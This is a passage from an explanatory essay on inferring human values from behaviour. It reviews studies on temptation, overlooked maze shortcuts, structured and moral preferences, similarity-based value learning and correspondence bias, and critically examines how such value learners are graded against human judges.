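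In the second study, participants saw no earlier episodes, weren't told that the agent was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. Their most common explanations were ones the model could represent, and the three highest-scoring types were the same for people and the model. Temptation was no longer the favourite explanation. People more often wrote that the agent hadn't known about the closer donut store, liked the second branch better, or expected the noodle shop to be open. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces the observed path only within a narrow range of utilities.

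People can evidently see Alice as someone who gave in, but whether they do depends heavily on what else they know about her. In ordinary life, they have no guarantee that she has read the map.

In the third study, fifty people watched an agent over three episodes go to the donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route, and were asked directly which it preferred. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants also judged that it did.

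That is 27 people against 23. If all 50 had answered by tossing a coin, the café would have come out at least this far ahead about a third of the time. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is about one standard error. The usual 95 per cent margin is nearly 14 points, so the share in the wider population could easily be anywhere from 40 to 68 per cent.

The two percentages also measure different things, since the model's 59 per cent is a degree of confidence and the 54 per cent is a share of people. If fifty participants were each 59 per cent confident in the café and gave the answer they thought more likely, all fifty would choose the café. The near-match could mean that people are as unsure as the model, or that about half of them reason like the model and the rest count visits.

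The study counts against the theory that people always take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one. If they did, hardly anyone would have answered "café", but 27 people did. The study does not establish that most people infer an underlying taste for vegetables despite the two donuts.

### Shortcuts that a walker may not see

Alice knows where everything is and fails to stick to her plan. The other experiment concerns people who carry out a sensible plan based on an incomplete picture of their surroundings. Psychologists call such a simplified picture a construal. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define the value of a construal *c* as

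$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here π<sub>*c*</sub> is the best plan according to the simplified picture, *U* is how well that plan works in the real situation, and *C* is the number of things the picture includes. Someone moving a coffee table can ignore the bookcase across the room without making their plan worse. If they also ignore the sofa behind them, they save a little more effort but fall over the sofa.

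There is good evidence that real people plan this way. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes containing seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that a planner balancing usefulness against complexity would have included. In a later experiment, after each maze, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been in it. Some mazes contained obstacles that mattered for planning but lay far from the best route, so closeness to it could not explain why people remembered them. The theory again predicted their memory. A model of behaviour should therefore include construals, whatever observers think about them.

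In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked whether observers take construals into account. Their mazes contain square blocks that look like solid obstacles, but some blocks have notches, squares in a slightly lighter blue that a walker can pass through. Each maze has a pink goal and a yellow goal. In some mazes, the pink goal can be reached only through a notch. A walker who prefers pink but hasn't noticed the notches will think the pink goal is out of reach and go to yellow.

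Ordinary IRL assumes that the walker knows how the maze works. It sees someone decline an open route to pink and concludes that they like yellow. Rane and colleagues compare this to an observer who sees a pedestrian standing in a bike lane and thinks the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. Their alternative algorithm infers the reward function *R* together with the walker's picture of how the maze works, written *T̃*, from the observed path ζ:

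$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

A walker who goes to yellow may now either like yellow or not have seen the notch. If the same walker goes to pink in another maze where no notch is needed, it becomes much more likely that the walker didn't see the notch in the first maze.

They also give a limit on how much harm the simpler method can do. Take the behaviour learned with construals and the behaviour learned without them, and compare how much reward each collects in the real task. The gap is at most

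$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's, |*R*|<sup>max</sup> is the largest possible reward in size, and the last term is the biggest mismatch between what an action really does and what the walker thinks it does. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1, so a misunderstanding can matter most to people who plan far ahead.

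This bound is useful only for slight misunderstandings. The mismatch term is 2 when an action's real and imagined outcomes have nothing in common, as when a walker mistakes an open notch for a wall. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula then gives 180. But the total discounted reward under those settings always lies between −10 and 10, so the gap could never exceed 20 anyway. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that large errors happen. Rane and colleagues needed simulations to show that.

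They simulated four walkers, each in three mazes, and gave the paths to both algorithms and to 100 people. For each walker, the participants judged two statements true or false: that the walker realised they could walk through notches, and that the walker preferred pink.

| Simulated walker | People who got the preference right | Reward-only algorithm | Joint algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees notches, prefers pink | 99 of 100 | Right | Right |
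| Misses notches, prefers pink | 70 of 100 | Confident and wrong | Right |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | 98 of 100 | Right | Right |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | 98 of 100 | Right | Right |

The second row is the important one. This walker went to yellow twice and to pink once, and the pink trip was in the only maze where pink was accessible without a notch. The reward-only algorithm assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. Seventy people answered correctly, far more than would have by guessing, and the other 30 made the same mistake as the algorithm.

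### Graded against the truth or against people

The researchers programmed the maze walkers' preferences, so they could measure how often people judged them wrongly. In the donut study, "accurate" means in agreement with human judges, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that people have expertise in reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they name developing other standards as one of two priorities for further work.

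It makes sense to use human judges because nobody can look up what a real dieter values, and asking the dieter yields one more human judgement, possibly made while tempted. In the model, Alice's preference is her undiscounted utility, roughly the view she takes of lunch from a distance, and the view she takes at the shop door is a distortion. Most people would probably agree, but this is a normative assumption, and it would still be needed if Alice were simulated with known numbers. The maze walker's mistake is less open to dispute, since anyone who wanted pink and learned about the notch would presumably use it.

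The maze experiment shows how human judges become a problem when they are wrong. Besides counting right answers, Rane and colleagues measured how closely each algorithm's answers correlated with people's average answers. The joint algorithm scored 0.970 and the reward-only algorithm 0.757. There are only four scenarios, and the algorithms disagree in just one of them, so the correlations repeat the information in the second row of the table. Anyone can reproduce both figures from the table by scoring a fully confident "true" as 1 and a fully confident "false" as −1. A program that is fully confident and right in all four scenarios then scores 0.970, and one that is just as confident but wrong only in the hard scenario scores 0.757.

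A perfect program therefore scores 0.970 on this measure. A program that was only 70 per cent sure in the hard scenario would score 1, because it would match people's answers exactly. The measure penalises a program for being right where people were divided. Here the penalty is tiny, and the measure still ranks the two algorithms correctly, but it would rank them the wrong way round if most people made the reward-only algorithm's mistake.

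Adding more judges helps only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, as in the hard maze, the majority is almost certain to be right. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often. A programmer who has only the judges' answers sees a clear majority in both situations, so they look alike.

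The donut study has a related problem. By majority vote, the right answer in its third part is "café". If three of the 27 people had changed their minds, the right answer would have been "donuts", and the simpler model that ignores temptation would have passed the test. This is a weak basis for preferring one value learner to another. It might be better to require that a program be unsure whenever people are divided, although the mazes show that people can also be divided about a question with a definite answer.

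Human judges can confirm that a value learner has reached their level, but this kind of grading can't distinguish improvement beyond that level from failure. If a program understood temptation better than people do, its disagreements with the judges would count as errors. This is presumably why Evans and colleagues wanted an alternative.

### Who thought of the explanation

Both experiments gave human judges favourable conditions. Walking to lunch past a donut shop is a very familiar situation, and the participants had presumably been tempted themselves. Notched mazes are unfamiliar, but Rane and colleagues made up for this in the instructions. They told participants that the notches can be hard to see, that people might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker always picks the goal in their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. They then asked participants directly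 whether the walker had realised that notches were passable.

Those rules make the hard scenario closer to a logic puzzle than to an everyday judgement. If the walker goes to pink when both goals are within reach, the walker prefers pink, and the trips to yellow must have some other cause. Participants had to combine the clues, but they did not have to think of the idea that a person might overlook an opening. Even so, 30 people out of 100 answered wrongly, which is a little discouraging.

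The 120 people in the first donut study also chose among supplied explanations, although Evans and colleagues took these from the most common answers in a pilot study. Participants came up with their own explanations only in the second donut study, where they preferred explanations based on ignorance and taste to those based on temptation. The high scores in these experiments therefore come mostly from choosing among a few hypotheses that included the true one, rather than from finding it unaided. This doesn't make the participants' judgements unreasonable.

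The algorithms had the same advantage to a greater degree. One program was built to allow for people being impatient, naive or misinformed, and the other to allow for walkers missing notches. The joint algorithm was also tested on walkers simulated using its own assumptions. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features, and that a hard-coded list of possible construals would clearly be insufficient. One of their examples is people who don't apply for federal financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A program without that possibility built in would infer that they weren't interested, but a human caseworker would probably realise that they might not know. Neither experiment measured this ability to think of explanations that haven't been supplied, which may be the most valuable part of human judgement to copy.

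### Inferring the limits of attention and foresight

Later researchers have mostly tried to get programs to recognise more kinds of mistakes, without asking human judges about them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who attend to only some of the objects on the road. On a small grid, hitting a parked car is far worse than hitting a traffic cone, and driving on ice makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. One driver tends not to notice ice. The researchers fitted standard IRL to this driver's routes and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver enjoyed it. The resulting imitation was still poor. It drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and crossed one of two ice patches where the original driver had used both about equally.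 This is more encouraging than the hard maze, because a programmer who sees a bad fit at least knows that something is missing from the model.

From the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method that allows for limited attention did well at estimating a tendency to overlook cones, but much less well at estimating a tendency to overlook parked cars. A parked car matters so much to the plan that most drivers take it into account even if they tend to overlook parked cars, so their routes reveal little about that tendency. In a more realistic simulator built on recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three attentional biases. Banerjee and colleagues assumed throughout that the reward function was known, so they inferred the drivers' mistakes given their values, whereas a value learner starts out knowing neither.

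How much an observer can learn also depends on how hard the task is. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated players who pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The observer had to infer whether each player planned one, two or three steps ahead. When the tree was two levels deep, the probability the observer gave to the true answer stayed at its starting value of one in three. With six levels, it rose to 0.64 on average. An observer who sees a person do only easy tasks cannot tell how short-sighted that person is, and may misread their values when they attempt something hard. But no single tree was best for every purpose, and shallower trees often revealed more per click.

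People can also be wrong about their own tastes because they are still discovering them. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers most. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from watching such a person. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as she does by guessing that she likes her latest choice best. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes everything else, since someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether she prefers comedies to westerns. If her choices instead settle into the softmax pattern, she still sometimes picks genres she likes less, and picks the better ones among them more often. The observer can then work out how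 much she likes each genre relative to the others by counting how often she chooses it. Counting fails for Alice because her mistakes, unlike this subscriber's early ones, do not fade.

All of these results concern simulated or idealised people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies adult volunteers in laboratory sessions of up to two hours, using a model in which foresight varies with the situation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) had already used human data, including chess games, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Their model treats a person as running a planning procedure whose results improve the longer it runs, and it infers both the person's goal and when they stop thinking. It predicted choices at least as well as the softmax rule, and the amount of thinking it inferred correlated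 with the chess players' strength. Playing strength can be measured without anyone judging what a player had in mind, but it checks only the estimate of the player's limits, and the goal in chess is already known.

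## Predicting values a person has never shown

Most of what people care about never shows up in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never found one there and run away, so a machine that learned only from his actions would have no evidence of this preference. The machine would have to predict everything a person values from the small part they reveal, which he calls the value generalization problem.

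This problem would remain even if someone solved the one Mindermann and Armstrong identified, because a machine could interpret all of a person's past choices correctly and still be wrong about values those choices never showed. The problem also gets worse as machines become more capable. A program that picks the next song only has to predict which songs a person will like, but one that can change the world in many ways has to predict how people feel about outcomes that have never happened, including new kinds of disaster.

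People seem to predict such values easily. De Font-Reaulx, for example, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He reasons that the cousin wants to stay healthy and unhurt, and that a scorpion would threaten this.

### What a flu jab is worth

De Font-Reaulx proposes using inverse planning to infer values from other values as well as from actions, because people want most things for the sake of something else. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

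$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r(o)* is its intrinsic value (what it is worth for its own sake) and the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the other outcomes it affects. The impact on each is the expected value if *o* happens minus the expected value if it doesn't:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

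This simplifies to how much better *x* is than its absence, multiplied by how much *o* raises the chance of *x*. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

His example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she puts her risk at 10 per cent without the jab and 4 per cent with it. The impact is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10), or 6. The jab will also certainly give her a sore arm, which is worth −2. If she considers being vaccinated neither good nor bad in itself, the jab is worth 6 − 2, or 4, to her.

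| Miriam's situation | Flu risk without and with the jab, as she sees it | Impact through flu | Value of the jab |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10%, 4% | 6 | 4 |
| Flu would be three times as bad for her | 10%, 4% | 18 | 16 |
| She knows she is already immune | 0%, 0% | 0 | −2 |
| She believes the jab gives people flu | 10%, 15% | −5 | −7 |

The calculation also works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam get the jab, and knows what she believes about it, can infer that avoiding a 6-percentage-point risk of flu is worth at least one sore arm to her, so the flu must be at least 33 points bad. If dinner with a sick friend would add 30 percentage points to her risk, that risk alone counts at least 10 points against going, as much as five sore arms. The observer therefore has some idea how Miriam would feel about such an invitation, even if she has never turned one down.

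The probabilities have to describe what the jab causes. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more often, and would then catch less flu even if the vaccine did nothing. De Font-Reaulx's calculation therefore treats the jab as if someone had made it happen, without changing any estimate of what usually leads to it.

### What a utility function leaves out

A utility function in the economist's sense only represents how a person ranks outcomes and, at most, how far apart they are. It can include that Miriam gives the jab a 4 and badly wants to avoid the flu, but not that she wants the jab *because* she wants to avoid the flu. If her doctor tells her she is already immune, someone who knows her reason can work out that the jab is now worth −2 to her, while someone with only the numbers would have to ask her again.

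De Font-Reaulx says IRL researchers make a related mistake by confusing reward with value. In reinforcement learning, a situation's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value also counts everything that is likely to follow. A program that sees Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then book more vaccinations for her after she became immune, and it would not learn that she minds having the flu.

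This is a fairer criticism of a badly chosen reward function than of IRL as a method. If a program's model of the world includes the flu and what vaccines do, the program can explain Miriam's choice by her wish to stay well. De Font-Reaulx himself says that reinforcement learning already has the tools to represent such connections. But someone still has to put the right outcomes into the model, and one vaccination can't show whether Miriam dislikes the flu or just likes being vaccinated.

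### How far a few choices go

Some evidence suggests that people consider how goods relate to each other when they predict someone's choices. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum point out that it makes little sense to ask whether someone prefers a bicycle frame or wheels, since that depends on which they already have. They gave 480 people short stories about a choice and asked what the character should choose next. In one, John picks a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. The following year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. Other stories used the same numbers for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels, or for goods that can replace each other.

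Participants answered differently when the goods had to go together, much as an economist's model predicted, but they showed no sign of distinguishing the other two kinds of goods. Two crude rules also did nearly as well as the model: keeping the proportions John chose last time, or taking the most of whatever he seemed to like. People may use the structure of someone's preferences only roughly. John is fictional, so nobody could check whether the participants' advice would have pleased him.

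Moral values show more clearly how structure saves data. A child sees adults help a few particular people and somehow learns how they would treat people the child has never seen them meet. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, suggest that the child learns how much weight each adult gives to a few general relationships. In their model, the value that person *i* places on person *j*'s welfare is

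$$\alpha_{i,j} = \phi_{i,j} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

where *f*<sup>p</sup> is 1 if the two people stand in relationship *p* and 0 otherwise, *w* is the weight that *i* gives to that relationship, and φ covers any special feeling that *i* has for *j*. Suppose a woman gives family a weight of 0.3, members of her own group 0.2 and people in general 0.1. With no special feelings involved, she values a cousin in her group at 0.6 and an outsider at 0.1. Anyone who has learned the three weights can predict how she would treat a cousin who has only just been born.

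Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. Each person's values were described by weights on six principles: self, family, own group, everyone, people one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. Learning how much each person values every other person separately would require estimating 380 numbers, but six weights per person require only 120. The learner also assumed that members of a group have similar weights, so it could use observations of one person to help estimate the weights of the others. Its data were people's decisions about whether to give something up for somebody else, or which of two others to help, and no decision appeared twice.

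The researchers report results after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisions. The learner quickly inferred the weights of its own family and group, but its estimates for the other group, whose members it seldom observed, remained very uncertain. Even 500 decisions come to 25 per member of the society, far more than Macron's cousin has provided. The learner also began with the correct list of principles, so the study shows that structure can make learning efficient when the assumed structure is right. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that a learner with too little built in will generalise badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent people's actual values. They also warn that values learned from a biased sample of people may contain those people's biases.

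A robot in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) has since learned from far fewer examples. People showed it a task one to three times without saying what the task was. A model trained on images and text writes several guesses at the person's intention as short computer programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then scores each guess by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the guess were right, and the model uses the scores to write better guesses.

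The scoring takes account of what the person could have done instead. A detour suggests an intermediate goal only if there was a more direct route. If someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way, they may have meant to keep it upright, or it may have stayed upright by luck. If only one in 50 efficient ways of moving the mug would happen to keep it upright, the demonstration favours the first explanation by 50 to 1.

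Zandonati and colleagues first tried this on a simulated table, with tasks such as moving the largest triangle to the top right and all the others to the bottom left. On the 25 tasks that were mainly spatial, the system succeeded in new layouts 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, it succeeded 19 and 22 per cent of the time. On harder tasks that also involved counting or conditions, it succeeded only 24 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 14 per cent without the scores. People who watched the demonstrations were also far from perfect at naming the task.

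In tests on a real robot arm, the system found the right intention in three of four longer tidying and sorting tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. Its plans for new scenes succeeded 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the rationality scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10 per cent, and the system never found the right intention. The difference is large, though it comes from a small sample of four tasks.

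The system needed few demonstrations partly because its image-and-text model had already learned much about what people tend to do with pots and mugs. It also inferred only which chore someone was doing, not whether they wanted a tidy table for its own sake or because guests were coming. That difference could matter a lot when the next chore is unfamiliar.

### Similarity as a guide to values

A learner can also predict a value without knowing the reason for it, if the new case resembles one it has seen. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a household robot that steals candy and is scolded for it. Its owner wants it to avoid similar acts without first committing each one. The robot will do so only if it groups actions roughly the way its owner does.

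They give a formula for a simple case. The learner has feedback on two actions, with ratings *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> measured from neutral. The two have a similarity of *c*<sub>p</sub> to each other, and each has a similarity of *c*<sub>g</sub> to a new action. If an action's similarity to itself is 1, the learner predicts that the new action will have a rating of

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1 + c_p}$$

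If both ratings are −30 and *c*<sub>p</sub> is 0.5, a learner that estimates the similarity at 0.8 predicts −32 for the new action and avoids it, while a learner that estimates the similarity at 0.1 predicts −4 and may well try it.

Wynn and colleagues began with simulated learners. The more they corrupted a learner's similarities, the less reward it earned and the more immoral actions it took. Learners with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a standard method that didn't use similarities at all. These results are less informative than they look, because the researchers calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores that the learner was supposed to discover, which gave a learner with perfect similarities most of the answer from the start.

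The experiment with human data is a better test. It used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and, separately, how similar the actions were. The researchers took other sets of similarities from 16 programs that turn text into numbers and from four versions of GPT. A learner using one of these sets spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions with feedback, then chose among the other 25 without it.

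Learners whose similarities were closer to people's chose better actions in both stages and did less harm while learning. The researchers repeated the experiment for ten qualities, including honesty and fairness, and got much the same result. When they instead rewarded the learners for choosing longer descriptions, human-like similarities were not the best guide, so they don't help with every task.

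The exception was predicting how difficult people would find an unseen action. Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage there, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on who is doing the action. This is a slight problem for anyone who wants to predict one particular person's values. For each of the ten qualities, the learners' target was the average rating of 20 people, and all the raters were English speakers in the United States. The experiment supports using human-like similarities to learn what such people broadly agree on.

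Two later studies suggest that the similarities are hard to get right. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain things, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. A good assistant would look for other doctors who explain well, rather than other family doctors. In the test, a user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The researchers then swapped the styles, so that the models had to choose between the user's preferred value and the user's preferred style. Nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 chose the option with the preferred value only 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made no difference, and telling them to follow the value raised the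 figure only to 33 per cent.

These models are now old, and their answers weren't strictly wrong, because the examples fitted both explanations perfectly. We also don't know whether people would do better, because the people who checked the test items were told which value the user held and only had to recognise it.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied how training a language model to act on one value changes how it acts on others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted this, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value to examples predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that comparing the definitions of values is a poor way to learn which ones go together, although the study concerns the values that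 models act on, and people may be different.

### Where the reasons stop

If someone keeps asking why a person wants something, the person soon runs out of reasons. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. The value left at the end of this chain of reasons is *r(o)*, and the formula doesn't help us find it.

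Even ordinary predictions can depend on why a person wants something. Miriam may want to avoid the flu because it is unpleasant or because she can't miss work. In the second case, she would care much less about catching it during her holidays. As with planners and rewards, an observer has to assume something that can't be learned from behaviour, in this case what people usually want for its own sake.

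De Font-Reaulx thinks the apparent complexity of human values is largely an illusion. He is probably right about people's attitudes to scorpions, but his own list of things people value includes Liverpool scoring a goal and the survival of the tiger. Someone who knows that a woman supports Liverpool can predict that she wants the goalkeeper to be fit, even if she has never mentioned him. They could not have predicted that she supports Liverpool from her wish for health, money or company.

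False beliefs cause a different problem, as in the last row of Miriam's table. She dislikes the flu as much as ever, but she thinks the jab causes it, so the jab is worth −7 to her. A machine has to use her beliefs to predict her behaviour, but to help her it could put the true probabilities into the same formula, which would give 4. A plain utility function doesn't allow this correction, because it doesn't separate what she wants from what she believes will get it.

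That doesn't settle which number the machine should act on. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless and would quit if he knew the truth, and leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke. Many people would want the machine to tell the smoker the truth and let him decide, but that is a view about how to treat people, which the machine couldn't calculate from his values. The machine could also be wrong about the facts, or about what he believes.

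### Prediction from other people's data

A machine could predict what a person will value from what similar people like, without a theory of why anyone wants anything. Spotify predicts whether someone will enjoy a band they have never heard, using their listening history and everyone else's. De Font-Reaulx also mentions a proposal to predict the treatment preferences of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. These methods can also predict intrinsic tastes, such as a love of brass bands, which the instrumental formula can only take as given.

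He argues that such methods can't cover all of human life. Many situations are so personal that other people's choices are a poor guide, and for outcomes that have never happened there are no earlier choices to count. Averages can also mislead, as Miriam's history shows. If 90 per cent of people like her want the vaccine, a statistical program will recommend it to her until someone adds immunity to the data, while a program that models why people get vaccinated can adjust at once.

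This overstates the contrast. The learners in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues also had no feedback on the second 25 actions, but they still chose well among them because they knew which actions were alike. A statistical method can handle a new case if it resembles old ones in relevant ways.

The scorpion example is a poor test of the two approaches, because a survey would show that almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, and that alone would predict what Macron's cousin wants. De Font-Reaulx's inference from the cousin's wishes for health and safety also starts with a statistical guess, since he assumes the cousin has those wishes because nearly everyone does. The most sensible design would probably use other people's data to estimate what someone wants for its own sake and causal reasoning to work out the rest, though it would still fail for people with unusual wishes, such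 as a cousin who breeds scorpions.

### New technologies and choices without a common scale

An unprecedented catastrophe would be bad for almost everything people care about, so their reactions to it are easy to predict. Reactions to new technologies are usually harder to predict. Suppose a brother and sister both want their widowed father to be less lonely. The brother thinks a conversational AI would keep him company between visits, and the sister thinks it would make him stop seeing his friends. They value the same things but reach opposite conclusions. To predict either conclusion, a machine would need information about what each sibling expects the technology to do, even if it already had a complete description of their basic values.

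*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people are divided over how human-like an AI model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. Nearly everyone wants truthfulness, but they define it in conflicting ways. Predicting that people want a truthful AI would therefore be correct, but a programmer would still not know what to build.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) questions whether people always have a preference to predict. It describes someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly nicer flat abroad would make moving the better choice, but many people would be just as torn as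 before. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people have such gaps. Giving each outcome a single number can't represent a preferential gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need them, rather than simply looking them up. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. This definition works well for an encounter with a scorpion, but it doesn't give a single answer when the judgement depends on how the encounter goes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a father with homophobic views who discovers that his child is gay. He may respond by giving less weight to group membership in general, and a machine that had extrapolated from everything he said before would then predict his values incorrectly.

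A defender of de Font-Reaulx can accept much of this. The impact of an outcome can be calculated separately for values such as health, freedom and security, without adding the results together. A scorpion in the bedroom is bad or neutral on nearly every count, so a machine can predict that someone won't want it without trading one value against another. For the would-be emigrant, the machine would find one option better for freedom and the other better for security, and could ask the person instead of making up a fixed trade-off between the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar. In their model, people first evaluate the options by each of their values, then weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. They suggest that a machine could invert this process much as inverse planning inverts ordinary planning.

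The two papers also agree that a machine can't extend someone's preferences to new cases without knowing the reasons for them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow more kinds of reasons. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, one thing is relevant to another by making it more or less likely. But a woman may refuse to lie to a patient because lying is dishonest, even if she doesn't expect the truth to do any good. To predict her behaviour, a machine has to know what counts as dishonest. If someone offers her a program that imitates her late husband's voice, the hard part of predicting her reaction may be working out whether she will see it as a kind of lie. De Font-Reaulx could add "acting honestly" to his list of outcomes, but the machine would still need to understand the concept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned approximate versions of many such concepts from human writing,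 and propose building that knowledge into more structured models of how people decide.

They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant would still have to foresee that its employer doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. But when the brother and sister disagree about their father's new companion, the assistant could predict perfectly what each of them wants and still not know whose wishes to follow.

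## Experiments on the errors people make about each other's minds

An assistant that predicted the brother's and sister's wishes the way a human friend would might also make a friend's mistakes. Psychologists have measured several of these mistakes in experiments. The harm each could do to a value learner depends on where it enters the Bayesian calculation. A wrong prior usually matters less as evidence comes in, but a wrong likelihood distorts how the observer interprets every new piece of evidence, and no evidence can support an explanation that the observer never considers.

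### Essays written to order

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some students read a defence of Castro and others read a criticism. The exam question, printed above the essay, either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

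If a writer was assigned a side, the side the essay takes should show almost nothing about the writer's own opinion. Readers still rated writers assigned to defend Castro as much more favourable to him than writers assigned to criticise him. Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had overlooked the instructions, so in a second experiment they presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. They also had some readers first write an essay for an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference.

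| | Average rating after a pro-Castro essay | Average rating after an anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, side prescribed | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, side prescribed | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers took the instructions into account, but only enough to close about half the gap. About half also remained in a third experiment, which used taped speeches for and against racial segregation. Psychologists now call this tendency correspondence bias. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, they have replicated it for more than 30 years and with other attitudes, mostly among American college students.

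The error is in the likelihood. Suppose one student in five supports Castro. If everyone assigned to defend him does so, supporters and opponents are equally likely to produce the essay, and the probability that this writer is a supporter stays at 0.20. A reader who assumes that only half of the opponents would have complied raises it to 0.33. If the reader repeats the mistake for five such essays by the same writer, treating each as separate evidence, the probability reaches 0.89.

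A value learner that copied this error would mistake people's duties for their desires. The longer it observed people at work, the more confident it would become that a defence lawyer approves of burglary, or that a call-centre worker loves the insurance policy she is scripted to promote.

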